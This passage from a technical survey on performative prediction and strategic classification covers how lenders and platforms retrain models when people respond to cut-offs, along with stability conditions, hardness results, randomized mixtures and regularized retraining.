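u = (1 − p)Δ²k / (2p + (1 − p)(3 − 2Φ(Δ/σ) + 2Δk)).

This formula and the numbers calculated from the uniform example below are not from the paper. The table gives the cut-off for Δ = 0.3. "Local only" means a more distant cut-off has a lower loss on the same data.

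| Error size σ | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.557 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 0.567 | 0.517 |
| 0.01 | 0.644 | 0.633 (local only) | 0.584 (local only) |

A larger non-strategic share or more noise brings the cut-off closer to θ_SL = 0.5. Full retraining also works well at σ = 0.3. With p = 0.5, a lender who starts at 0.5 comes within 0.001 of the stable cut-off in one refit.

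Jagadeesan and colleagues also repeated their simulation with 100,000 people under noisy response, with σ² = 0.1. The noise damped the large swings they had found under perfect best response, and the fully strategic population settled at a lower cut-off than before. But this variance makes σ about 0.32, almost a third of the distance between the centers of the two groups, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when people make only small errors.

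### A few people with perfect aim

Assuming that responses are imprecise makes stable points robust to people who never respond, but not to people who respond perfectly. An example of the second case is a version of the uniform example in which a small random share of the population knows the cut-off exactly, while everyone else is either noisy or non-strategic.

The perfect responders bring back the spike and the gap, so at any cut-off below 0.65 the lender gains by moving just above the spike. By the formula, the cut-off that would be stable for the rest of the population alone is below 0.65 for any σ, and the slope for this group is positive at every cut-off above it. At 0.65 or higher, the lender therefore gains by lowering the cut-off slightly into the gap. Since the lender can gain by moving from any cut-off, no locally stable point exists.

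This reverses the earlier fragility, since one perfect responder in a thousand is now enough to remove the stable points. Jagadeesan and colleagues' theorem still holds because it covers only deviations that keep the combined response smooth. The effect is also small when there are few perfect responders. With σ = 0.3, 1% perfect responders, and half of the remaining population non-strategic, moving the cut-off above the spike at 0.529 lowers the error rate by only 0.07 percentage points. Full retraining would move the cut-off between about 0.53 and 0.55. With mostly perfect responders and the same share of non-strategic people, the swings would be several times as large.

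### Stable only against small changes

When people aim well but not perfectly, a locally stable cut-off may not survive full retraining. With p = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, where a typical error is a thirtieth of the reach, the locally stable cut-off is 0.633. On the current data, lowering the cut-off first raises the error rate by about 0.06 percentage points, because it lets in agents who stopped just short of 0.633. Lowering it further admits mainly non-strategic people, most of whom would repay, so the error rate then falls. Any cut-off from about 0.606 down to 0.5 has a lower error rate than 0.633, and 0.5 is best, with an error rate 0.57 percentage points lower.

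A lender who refits fully therefore leaves 0.633 for 0.5. Starting from 0.5, full retraining gives

0.526, 0.548, 0.568, 0.586, 0.601, 0.613, 0.622, 0.5, …

and the cycle repeats. The climb heads toward the locally stable cut-off, but at 0.622 dropping back to 0.5 is already the better choice. Under perfect best response with p = 0.5, retraining also climbed to 0.62 before it dropped. A locally stable point exists in the noisy population and not in the other, but a lender who refits fully would see much the same pattern in both.

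As σ shrinks toward 0, the locally stable cut-off approaches 0.65 for every p below 1. The range of small changes against which it is stable also shrinks, and disappears at σ = 0. As σ grows, the cluster spreads out until it covers the dip in the loss at lower cut-offs. For p = 0.5, the locally stable cut-off becomes stable against changes of any size once σ exceeds about 0.023, or 8% of the reach. In this example, then, people don't have to be very imprecise for the repair to work fully, but a σ just above 0 isn't enough.

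### Reaching the point by small steps

A lender who takes small gradient steps uses only the slope at the current cut-off, so the better cut-off at 0.5 makes no difference. With p = 0.5 and σ = 0.01, a step size of 0.05 takes the lender from 0.5 to 0.590, 0.619, 0.629 and 0.632, close to the stable cut-off of 0.633. A step size of 0.2 is too large, because each step overshoots and, near the stable cut-off, multiplies the distance from it by −1.69. At σ = 0.3, any step size below 0.97 works. When σ is small, the largest step size that works is roughly proportional to σ, so the lender has to move slowly when responses are precise.

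The lender also has to estimate the slope. In a finite sample, the 0–1 loss is a step function with slope zero almost everywhere, so the usual gradient calculation doesn't help. The lender must instead compare how many people in a narrow band around the cut-off repay with how many default. That takes a lot of data and is a deliberate change from ordinary refitting.

Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, prove a more general result for smooth losses that need not be convex, such as those of neural networks. Their lender deploys a model, draws a case from the resulting data, takes one gradient step and deploys again. They measure how far a model is from local stability by the squared size of its average gradient on the data its deployment produces. After T steps, this measure is on average of order 1/√T plus a remainder proportional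 to the sensitivity ε. The remainder arises because the data shift after every step, which can undo part of the progress. It falls to order ε² if the lender uses exact gradients, and also shrinks if the lender takes several steps between deployments. Xie (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, reduces the random error in the gradients and gets a faster rate of 1/T, with a remainder of order ε² + ε⁴.

Li and Wai's theorem lets the lender measure sensitivity in total variation if the loss is bounded. This suits noisy response, where that sensitivity is at most (1 − p)/(2σ). But the theorem also requires the loss on each case to be smooth, so the lender would have to replace the 0–1 loss with a smooth approximation.

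With more than one parameter, even tiny steps can lead away from a stable point. Li and Wai note that the average gradient on a model's own data need not be the gradient of any fixed function, so the steps need not decrease any single function. For example, suppose a model consists of two numbers (a, b), deploying it produces data with average (a − b, a + b), and the loss is half the squared distance between model and data. The only stable point is (0, 0). From any other model, a gradient step of size η is perpendicular to the line from the stable point, so it multiplies the distance to that point by √(1 + η²). The models therefore spiral outward for every step size, and they also do so under full retraining.

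Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that no procedure, however clever, is likely to find a stable point quickly in general. They start with any continuous map M from an allowed set of models into itself, and suppose that deploying θ produces data at the point (1 − λ)θ + λM(θ), for some small λ. Under the squared loss above, the stable points are exactly the points that M leaves in place. A fast method for finding stable points would therefore also quickly find the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem, a problem computer scientists believe is hard. Finding a stable point is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, even when the models lie in a cube, the data respond linearly, and ρ is only slightly above 1. In the worst case, a lender who learns about the population only by refitting needs exponentially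 many refits.

This difficulty doesn't arise with a single cut-off. The lender raises the cut-off if most people right at it would default, and lowers it if most would repay. In a smooth population, the lender can halve the remaining range with each deployment and, after ten, locate a locally stable cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001.

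## The view that a random choice among models is enough

Repeated halving can find a stable point for a single cut-off when responses are smooth, but no such shortcut exists in general for models with many parameters. When responses jump, a stable point may not exist. Farina and Perdomo reply that the lender can choose at random among several models and doesn't need a single stable one. The random choice as a whole can be stable however people respond, provided the loss is convex. The 0–1 loss of a cut-off is not convex, so the remedy only partly works in that case.

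### Why a single stable model is hard to find

The hardness result by Anagnostides and colleagues, from the previous section, concerns a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. One example is finding an endpoint in a huge network of one-way paths that never branch or merge, given one starting point. The path from that point must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, including finding a Nash equilibrium, where no player of a game gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists don't expect any PPAD-hard problem to have a fast method.

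Anagnostides and colleagues disguise a game as a retraining problem. Each of d players has two actions, and θᵢ is the probability that player i takes the first one. Let Fᵢ(θ) be what player i loses per unit by raising θᵢ. Suppose that deploying θ produces data at the point

z = θ − λF(θ),

for some small λ, and that the loss is again half the squared distance between model and data. The gradient at the deployed model is then λF(θ), so the model is stable exactly when no player wants to change strategy. In the games they use, F is linear and moves by at most one unit per unit of change in θ. The sensitivity, which equals ρ for this loss, is therefore at most 1 + λ.

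A smaller λ brings ρ closer to 1 but also shrinks the gradient, so the lender needs a more precise answer to recover the equilibrium. If the lender tolerates an error of α, the problem is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most 1 + α/0.0147, or about 1.007 for α = 0.0001. This limit can't be lowered much, because fast methods exist when ρ is at most 1, and a 2025 result by Diakonikolas covers ρ up to 1 plus an amount proportional to α, in time polynomial in 1/α.

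Non-strategic people raise the threshold at which the problem can become hard, but hard cases still exist above it. Under squared loss, only the average of the data matters. If a share p of people never respond, the others can produce the same average as a fully strategic population, and so the same hard problem, by responding 1/(1 − p) times as strongly. The hard cases therefore begin just above (1 − p)ρ = 1, where the contraction theorem stops applying.

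Real applicants have no reason to respond in a way that encodes a game. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find stable points in standard strategic classification, and suspect it may be easier. They prove that it is hard in a version where the lender also sets the cost of changing one's features, for instance through audits.

### Stable mixtures of models

Suppose the lender draws its model θ from a probability distribution ν over models. People respond to the model drawn, and the lender pools the data from all the draws. The stability gap of ν is

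(average of R(θ, θ) over θ from ν) − (minimum over φ of the average of R(θ, φ) over θ from ν).

The gap is how much better the best fixed model would do on the pooled data than the lender's random choice. The mixture ν is α-stable if this gap is at most α. If ν always picks the same model, α-stability is ordinary approximate stability.

The probabilities in ν describe the lender's choice among models, and p describes the makeup of the population. The two are separate, so a lender can use a mixture of models on an entirely strategic population, or a single model on a mixed one.

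### The no-regret theorem

Online learning theory studies a learner who picks a model θ(t) each round, then sees a case z(t) and suffers the loss on it. After T rounds, the regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − minimum over φ of Σ ℓ(z(t); φ).

A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret, Regret(T)/T, below a bound that shrinks to zero, even if an opponent picks each case after seeing the model. Several common training methods are no-regret for convex losses.

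A lender can run any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss and then choose uniformly at random among the T models it deployed. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture has a stability gap of at most Regret(T)/T, on average over the random data. The proof compares the mixture with an arbitrary fixed model φ.

1. **Write out the gap.** The mixture's disadvantage against φ is the average over t of R(θ(t), θ(t)) − R(θ(t), φ).
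2. **Use the observed cases.** Replace each term by the difference the lender actually saw, ℓ(z(t); θ(t)) − ℓ(z(t); φ), and call the error V(t).
3. **Bound the observed part.** By the definition of regret, the observed differences add up to at most Regret(T).
4. **Remove the errors.** The algorithm fixes θ(t) before z(t) arrives, and z(t) is a fresh draw from D(θ(t)). Given everything that happened before, V(t) is therefore zero on average. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale difference sequence, and its expected sum is zero.

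This proof needs no limit on sensitivity because, unlike the contraction proof, it never compares the data from two models, D(θ) and D(θ′). The data's response to the model can therefore jump or be arbitrarily strong. For a guarantee that holds with high probability in a single run, the paper also assumes that the loss changes at a bounded rate with the model, and adds a sampling term that shrinks roughly like 1/√T.

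### Retraining on all past data

In the example where the outcome is 1 for θ up to 1/2 and 0 for larger θ, no model is stable, and plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Choosing at random between those two models doesn't help, because each has a loss of 1 on the data it produces. A fixed prediction of 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 on the pooled data, which is 0.75 lower.

Now suppose the lender retrains on all past data instead of only the latest. Under squared loss, each new model is the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the lender deploys

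0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, …

From the third round on, the deployed model is exactly 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even rounds. Farina and Perdomo's printed formula puts the models at or just below 1/2, but direct calculation puts them at or just above it. The models approach 1/2, while the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. After 100 rounds, the uniform mixture over the deployed models has an average loss of 0.275. The best fixed model has a loss of 0.25 on the same data, so the gap is 0.025 and still shrinking. The mixture's loss also approaches 1/4, the lowest that any single model can achieve in this example.

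The lender can make the gap as small as it likes here by mixing models, but no mixture makes it exactly zero. Choosing with equal probability between 1/2 and a slightly larger number, h + 1/2, leaves a gap of about h/2. At h = 0 the two models are the same, every outcome is 1, and the mixture is no longer stable.

### Rates, and how many models the lender must deploy

Let G be the largest possible size of the gradient and B the largest distance between two allowed models. For convex losses, taking one gradient step per round with shrinking step sizes gives a gap of at most

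(3/2)GB/√T.

If the loss is γ-strongly convex, the bound improves to

(G²/2γ)(1 + ln T)/T,

either for gradient steps of size 1/(γt) or for retraining on all past data. For a single prediction between 0 and 1 under squared loss, G = γ = 2 and B = 1. The convex bound then falls below 0.01 after 90,000 rounds, and the strongly convex one after about 760.

Squared loss and logistic loss are usually not strongly convex on each case when the model has several features. They satisfy a weaker condition, exp-concavity, if the features and parameters are bounded. The online Newton step method then shrinks the gap at a rate of order d(ln T)/T, where d is the number of parameters.

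A lender who deploys monthly would need 63 years to complete even 760 rounds. Each round needs only one new case, so the obstacle is the number of deployments rather than the amount of data. Farina and Perdomo address this in their companion paper, where they observe that a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day and still manage only a few dozen deployments a year. For convex losses, their procedure finds an α-stable mixture in about d ln(1/α) deployments, up to smaller factors, using on the order of 1/α² data points at each. They also prove that, for α below roughly 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

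After each deployment, the procedure uses the average gradient to discard part of the space of models. At the end, it computes how often to use each model it tried. With one parameter, this is repeated halving. In the jumping example, the lender deploys 1/2 and sees outcomes of 1, so it keeps the upper half of the range. At 3/4 it sees outcomes of 0 and keeps the lower part of what remains. It then deploys 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and 33/64, and reaches 65/128, about 0.508, on the seventh deployment. An equal mixture of 1/2 and 65/128 has a gap of about 0.004.

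If the loss meets the contraction theorem's assumptions and ρ ≤ 1, the lender can replace the mixture found this way with the single model whose parameters are the mixture's averages. That model is α-stable. In the jumping example, averaging gives 0.504, which makes every outcome 0, so the lender has to keep randomizing.

### Mixed populations

The theorem's proof does not use the share p. With a convex loss and a bounded set of models, a lender can reach an approximately stable mixture whether nobody, everybody or some unknown fraction of the population is strategic, without knowing who responds.

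In some cases the models also converge. In the account-use example with b = −1.5 and only strategic customers, plain retraining gave growing swings. Retraining on all past data instead gives 0, 1, 0.25, 0.375, 0.391 and so on, approaching the stable point of 0.4.

Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to data that depend on every earlier model, which covers people who respond late and non-strategic people whose data drift over time. In this setting, the guarantee applies to the sequence of models the lender has already used, because a mixture of old models may not produce the same data again. They also extend the theorem to any number of learners who share a population. If each learner runs a no-regret algorithm, none could have done better on average with a fixed model. Piliouras and Yu's chaotic market does not contradict this result, because its learners keep a fixed learning rate instead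 of reducing it.

### Can the lender randomize over cut-offs?

The guarantees above don't cover a lender who chooses a cut-off by minimizing the 0–1 loss. Without convexity, there may be no approximately stable mixture. In the companion paper's counterexample, deploying θ between 0 and 1 makes the outcome θ, and the loss of a prediction φ is 1 − (outcome − φ)². Every model therefore has the highest possible loss, 1, on its own data. On the pooled data from any mixture, either 0 or 1 has a loss at least 1/4 lower.

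A lender could allow only a grid of, say, 101 cut-offs and choose among them with multiplicative weights, a standard randomized algorithm that favors cut-offs with few past errors. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that the data don't depend on which cut-off the lender draws. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes two models of randomization, according to whether people see the drawn classifier before they respond. If they do, the data can depend on the draw, so the guarantee may not hold.

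If they do see it, no mixture is nearly stable in the uniform example with reach Δ = 0.3 and a share p of non-strategic people strictly between 0 and 1. (The calculations for this example are not from the papers.) Whatever mixture the lender uses, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 does better on the pooled data by at least p times the average squared distance of the lender's cut-offs from 0.5. A nearly stable mixture would therefore have to keep almost all its cut-offs close to 0.5. But then a slightly higher cut-off would do better still, because it would exclude nearly all the spikes of strategic people, most of whom would default.

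At p = 0.5, the best possible mixture has a gap of about 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for the best single cut-off. Randomizing helps a little, but it can't bring the gap to zero. The endless retraining cycle does worse, with an average error rate of 28.2%, while a fixed cut-off of 0.59 would have 26.3% on the same pooled data.

*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) gives algorithms whose average regret vanishes even though people see the drawn classifier, but this doesn't imply a stable mixture. Regret here compares the lender's performance with how the best fixed classifier would have performed if people had responded to it, whereas stability compares classifiers on the same data.

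If people must respond before the draw, the grid works. If we treat the list of probabilities as the model, the expected 0–1 loss is a weighted average of the losses of the 101 cut-offs. This average is linear in the probabilities, and therefore convex, so the no-regret theorem applies for every p. Multiplicative weights brings the average regret below 0.01 after about 23,000 rounds. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives another reason to hide the draw, which is that people can't tell which classifier to game if they don't know which one they face. In practice the lender would have to make a new draw after each applicant's features were fixed, since applicants would soon learn a cut-off that stayed in force for a month.

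A lender can also fit predicted risks with a convex loss and then apply a cut-off, as in the earlier least-squares example. The theorem covers the fitting step even if applicants see the model. However, the resulting mixture is stable for the loss used in fitting but may not be stable for the 0–1 loss.

### Objections to randomizing

Braverman and Garg (2020) observe in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* that a randomized classifier is not a stable best response for the decision-maker. Once applicants have chosen their features, some fixed classifier does at least as well, so the decision-maker is tempted to stop randomizing. Farina and Perdomo's definition partly resolves this problem, because no fixed model does noticeably better than a stable mixture on the pooled data.

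A lender who looks at only one model's data is again tempted to change the model. In the jumping example, the data from 1/2 contain only outcomes of 1, so the best prediction for them is 1, while the best prediction for the data from 0.508 is 0. A lender who kept one drawn model for a year and then retrained on that year's data would start the alternation again. Stability on average is therefore useful only to a lender who commits to pooling data across the models. Braverman and Garg doubt that anyone could hold institutions to a particular random rule, especially in a market with several classifiers. They suggest making the features noisier instead, which is easier for an outsider to arrange.

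Randomizing can also give similar people different decisions. In Wisconsin's public schools, for example, the draw could decide whether a student near the cut-off for predicted risk gets extra help. A fixed cut-off also separates nearly identical students, and always in the same way, whereas a draw gives them similar chances beforehand. Drawing one model for a whole school year would treat that year's students alike, but the schools would then need several years of data before they could pool it.

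Finally, a stable mixture may predict badly. Perdomo showed in 2025 how to find randomized predictions that are at least approximately calibrated however people respond. Calibration means that among the people given a 70% chance of an outcome, 70% have it. He also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a sufficiently strong form of calibration implies stability under squared loss. He assumes that predictions affect outcomes but not features, so his result doesn't cover applicants who change their features to get a loan.

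The same paper gives an example of a calibrated, stable mixture with almost the highest loss possible. If the prediction is at most 1/2, the true chance of the outcome is 0.01 higher than predicted, and otherwise it is 0.01 lower. An equal mixture of 1/2 and a number just above it is correct on average, and its stability gap is close to zero. But both predictions amount to little more than a coin toss, so the loss is about 0.25. A lender who always predicted 0 would see the outcome 1% of the time, for a loss of 0.01.

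## The view that a fixed signal in the data steadies retraining under strong feedback

When feedback is strong, plain retraining can diverge even in the simplest linear examples. Hardt proposes a remedy that keeps a single deployed model. Outcomes usually depend partly on what he calls the stable signal, something the model cannot influence, such as how good a video is. He proves that a small change to the training procedure makes retraining converge to a multiple of this signal, even when the model's influence on outcomes is many times larger.

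### The model and the penalty

Let h(x) be the deployed model's prediction for feature x. Hardt assumes that the average outcome at x is

a·f*(x) + b·h(x),

where f* is the signal, a > 0 is its strength and b is the feedback slope. In his example, x is a video and the outcome is how long a visitor watches it. The signal is the video's quality, and h(x) is the watch time the platform predicts, which decides how prominently it displays the video. In the earlier linear examples, m played the role of a·f*(x).

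The platform refits by choosing the prediction function f that minimizes the average of

(f(x) − y)² + δ f(x)²,

where it sets the penalty δ ≥ 0 itself. If the model can assign any prediction to any x, the platform can solve this problem separately at each x. Write v for the prediction there and ȳ for the average outcome. The slope of the loss in v is 2(v − ȳ) + 2δv, which is zero at v = ȳ/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore gives

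hₜ₊₁(x) = (a·f*(x) + b·hₜ(x)) / (1 + δ).

Setting both sides equal to the same function gives the fixed point

h_δ(x) = a·f*(x) / (1 + δ − b),

and each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining converges from every start exactly when |b| < 1 + δ. The platform doesn't have to know b for this. It only needs a penalty large enough for the strongest feedback it considers possible.

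This is the same contraction condition, applied to a more sharply curved loss. The penalty raises the curvature from 2 to 2(1 + δ), so ρ falls from |b| to |b|/(1 + δ). Perdomo and colleagues already used a penalty this way in their credit simulation. Hardt's contribution is to show that retraining always ends up at a multiple of f*, however much deployment changes the mix of videos people watch.

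### A case with strong feedback

Take two equally common videos, A with f* = 1.4 and B with f* = 0.2, and let a = 1 and b = 3. The platform starts with the two the wrong way round, predicting 0.2 for A and 1.4 for B. The table shows the predictions for A and B under plain retraining, under a penalty of δ = 5, and under a rescaling method described below. (The numerical examples in this section are not from the paper unless the text says so.)

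| Refits | Plain (A, B) | Penalty δ = 5 (A, B) | Rescaled (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 1.4 | 0.2, 1.4 | 0.2, 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.0, 4.4 | 0.333, 0.733 | 0.585, 1.287 |
| 2 | 7.4, 13.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.868, 1.117 |
| 3 | 23.6, 40.4 | 0.433, 0.233 | 1.058, 0.938 |
| Limit | none | 0.467, 0.067 | 1.4, 0.2 |

Under plain retraining, both predictions grow indefinitely and B always stays ahead of A. The initial mistake persists because viewers keep watching whatever the platform promotes. With the penalty, each round halves the distance to the limit, and A is ahead after three refits.

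However, the predictions are far too low. At the limit, the model predicts 0.467 for A, but viewers watch A for 1.4 + 3 × 0.467 = 2.8, six times as long. In general, the final prediction is the true average divided by 1 + δ. The final model is a stable point for the penalized loss but not for squared loss.

If the penalty δ equals b, the limit is a·f*(x), the best prediction for a world in which nobody reacts to the model. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, pursue the same target in a similar linear model with feedback below 1. They find that the best penalty is roughly proportional to the average strength of the feedback.

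They use a standard ridge penalty, which shrinks the model's weights instead of its predictions, so the limit depends on how much each feature varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a weight of 1 in the signal, the feedback slope is 0.5 and the ridge penalty is 1. By their formula, retraining settles at a weight of 0.667 for a feature with variance 1 but 1.333 for a feature with variance 4. A platform using this penalty could therefore produce a different ranking from the one the signal implies.

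### What two refits reveal

Subtracting one update from the next removes the signal:

hₜ₊₂(x) − hₜ₊₁(x) = b/(1 + δ) · (hₜ₊₁(x) − hₜ(x)).

Dividing a change in the prediction by the previous change, then multiplying by 1 + δ, therefore gives b. The signal is then a·f*(x) = (1 + δ)hₜ₊₁(x) − b·hₜ(x), and the stable point without a penalty is a·f*(x)/(1 − b). In the table's penalty column, A's prediction rises by 0.133 and then by 0.067. The ratio is 0.5, so b = 6 × 0.5 = 3, and A's signal is 6 × 0.333 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4.

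Calculating the stable point from the first few models works even when retraining diverges. In the account-use example with b = −1.5, the lender can work out the stable point of 0.4 from the first three models (0, 1 and −0.5) and deploy it directly.

It is much less useful when b is above 1. The two videos have their stable point at −0.7 for A and −0.1 for B, but watch time can't be negative, and the order is wrong. Whenever b > 1, the stable point without a penalty is a negative multiple of the signal, so it reverses the ranking. At b = 1 no such point exists, because each prediction would have to equal itself plus a·f*(x). Penalized retraining still has a fixed point there, at a·f*(x)/δ.

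The calculation also assumes that only the model changed between the two refits. Suppose b = 0.5, and the signal rises from 1 to 1.1 after the first refit for reasons unrelated to the model. Plain retraining from 0 gives 1 and then 1.6. The platform would infer a feedback slope of 0.6 and a stable point of 2.5, when the true stable point is now 2.2. Hardt points out this limitation. Convergence is less sensitive to such changes. If the feedback varies over time but its size always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, the influence of the starting model still dies out, and under a seasonal pattern the models settle into a seasonal cycle.

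### Rescaling the predictions

A platform that only ranks videos doesn't need the size of its predictions. As an alternative to the penalty, Hardt rescales the predictions after every refit to have root mean square 1 over a fixed reference population. The signal f* is scaled the same way. The platform deploys the rescaled model zₜ, refits to get a·f* + b·zₜ, and rescales again.

Prediction functions behave like arrows here, with the root mean square as their length. Let φ be the angle between the deployed model and f*. An angle of zero means that the two agree exactly. The refitted arrow has a component a + b cos φ along f* and a component b sin φ at right angles to it. Let r be its length and φ′ its angle to f*. By the half-angle formula for the tangent,

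tan(φ′/2) = b sin φ / (r + a + b cos φ).

An arrow is at least as long as its component in any direction, and the component along the old model is b + a cos φ. So r is at least that large, and the denominator is at least (a + b)(1 + cos φ). Hence

tan(φ′/2) ≤ b/(a + b) · tan(φ/2).

The factor b/(a + b) is below 1 for every positive b, so the model turns toward the signal however strong the feedback is, unless it starts exactly opposite to f*.

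Strong feedback slows convergence to the signal. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, so the factor is 0.9. A model that starts at right angles to the signal is then guaranteed to come within about one degree of it after 44 rounds. If quality accounts for only 1%, the same guarantee requires 459 rounds.

Both methods preserve the ranking but not the absolute numbers. The ranking is enough for a lender who approves the best 1,000 applicants each month, but not for one who sets interest rates by predicted default risk. A rule such as "accept anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying" also stops working. With a penalty of 1, the refitted prediction is never above 50%, even for people who always repay.

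The theorem doesn't cover negative feedback, and rescaling can do harm there. If b is negative and larger in size than a, a model that matches the signal perfectly produces outcomes in the reverse order. The next refit restores the right order, and the ranking continues to flip every round. A platform whose predictions are self-defeating should instead use the penalty, which works for either sign of b.

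### Adding people who ignore the prediction

Suppose a share p of viewers ignore the platform's placement, perhaps because they search for videos by name, and their watch time averages c·f*(x). The overall average is then

(pc + (1 − p)a)·f*(x) + (1 − p)b·h(x).

As before, the feedback slope falls to (1 − p)b, but the signal's strength now changes too, to a weighted average of c and a. Penalized retraining converges when (1 − p)|b| < 1 + δ. For the two videos, where b = 3, the penalty had to exceed 2. If half of the viewers ignore placement, it only has to exceed 0.5.

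The effect on rescaled retraining can be larger, because the signal may grow while the feedback shrinks. In the click example, if half the visitors choose by quality alone, so that c = 1, the signal's strength rises from 0.1 to 0.55 and the feedback falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The factor per round drops from 0.9 to 0.45, so retraining takes six rounds to achieve what previously took 44.

A penalty also helps in the account-use example at b = 1.5, which had no stable point at p = 1/3. With δ = 2, the final prediction falls smoothly from 0.667 when everyone is strategic to 0.5 at p = 1/3 and 0.333 when nobody is strategic. The final prediction is a third of the true average at every mix.

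All this assumes that the same share of people ignores the prediction at every x. Suppose one video has a signal of 1 and all its viewers respond to placement, giving a slope of 1.5. Another has a signal of 1.2, but only a third of its viewers respond, so its slope is 0.5. With δ = 2, retraining settles at 1/1.5 = 0.667 for the first video and 1.2/2.5 = 0.48 for the second. The first video is wrongly ranked above the second, which has the higher signal, and more retraining won't correct this.

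Hardt derives the general formula for feedback that varies with x and notes that the stable point may then differ in direction from the signal. His extension of the rescaling theorem to uneven feedback doesn't cover this case, because it requires feedback that leaves the direction of f* unchanged. The platform can still apply the two-refit calculation to each video separately and rank the videos by the signals it recovers. But the claim that retraining itself finds the right ranking depends on feedback being equally strong everywhere, and a non-strategic minority concentrated among certain items or borrowers is enough to make it fail.

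If non-strategic people also have different tastes, retraining converges to a blend of the two groups' signals, and the resulting ranking may suit neither group.

### Language models trained on generated text

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models whose training text comes partly from earlier models. With unlimited data, a model trained with the standard loss matches the next-word probabilities of its training text. If a share λ of each round's text comes from the latest model and the rest from a fresh source, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the source by λ. Fresh text acts like a non-strategic share of p = 1 − λ, while generated text has a feedback slope of 1 and no signal of its own. The gap still closes if the fresh share shrinks toward zero, as long as the shares sum to infinity over time, which they do if they shrink like 1/t but not like 1/t².

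Developers who keep all their old text make slower progress. If 10% of each addition is fresh, halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a similar condition for finite samples from a bell curve, where sampling errors also feed into later rounds. If less than half of each new batch is generated, the error in the estimated mean shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone. Above half, it shrinks more slowly. They also repeatedly retrained an image generator on a growing pool of images. Its quality rose above the first model's whenever new batches contained some real images, although the improvement eventually stopped when the generated share was large.

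### Why the result does not cover cut-offs

Hardt lets deployment change the frequency of each feature value in almost any way. The best prediction at x is an average over the people with features x, so it doesn't depend on how many there are. He requires only that deployment neither empties a range of features that had people in it nor puts a positive share of people in a range where the reference population has none.

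The result also extends beyond squared loss. It mainly requires the best prediction to be affine in the deployed one, meaning a fixed part plus a linear part. For example, suppose the chance of a click follows an S-shaped curve in the model's score, with log-odds a·f*(x) + b·h(x). If the platform trains with logistic loss, its scores follow the same recursion as before.

Strategic applicants break these conditions because changing their features does not change their outcomes. If someone with a 30% chance of repaying moves to a score where others have a 50% chance, the average repayment rate at that score falls. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, note that strategic classification falls outside the setting where predictions affect only outcomes. Hardt's setting allows features to shift, but the average outcome at each x must still follow his formula.

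Under perfect best response, the spike at the cut-off violates the condition on where people may appear, because it puts a positive share of the population on a single point. If everyone is strategic, the gap below the cut-off violates the condition too. Noisy responses fill the gap and spread out the spike, but then the best prediction is not affine.

The uniform example, where a person's chance of repaying equals their feature x and the reach is 0.3, shows this. Suppose half the population is non-strategic and the strategic half misjudges the cut-off by a typical error of 0.01. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted chance of at least 1/2, so the predictors x + 0.1, x and x − 0.1 put the cut-off at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The predictor x is the average of the other two, so if retraining were affine, its refit would be the average of their refits.

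When the cut-off is 0.4 or 0.6, almost nobody moves to 0.5. The people there repay half the time, so the refitted prediction at 0.5 is 50%. When the cut-off is 0.5, strategic people from as low as 0.2 move there, and the refitted prediction is about 37%.

A lender who chooses the cut-off by minimizing the 0–1 loss is even farther from meeting Hardt's conditions, because the best decision at each x is either yes or no. Adding a smooth penalty on the cut-off would not remove the jump in the loss at the spike, and that jump causes the cycle in a mixed population.

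Cut-offs can cause trouble even if nobody changes their features, because an outcome that jumps when a doctor or school acts on a threshold is not affine in the prediction either. A penalty may still help, but it is not guaranteed to. In the earlier example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 as the prediction passes 1/2, a penalty of δ = 1 makes retraining settle at 1/2, the best single model. With δ = 0.5, retraining alternates between 0 and 0.667 forever.

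## How people respond to cut-offs in practice

Whether a mixed population has a stable cut-off depends largely on how strategic people respond to it. They may land exactly on the cut-off, leaving a gap below it, or scatter around it. Evidence on this comes from credit scores, restaurant ratings, school exams, taxes and a field experiment in Kenya. It clearly shows that people respond to rules, but it is much less clear about how precisely they respond.

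### Smooth distributions around known cut-offs

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite American credit scores as a case with no gap just below the cut-off. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and in 2003 lenders commonly required at least 620 for a prime-rate loan. If borrowers had responded perfectly to that rule, scores would have piled up at 620, with almost none just below. But the distribution in the 2003 data, which Hardt, Price and Srebro analyzed in 2016, looks continuous across the whole range.

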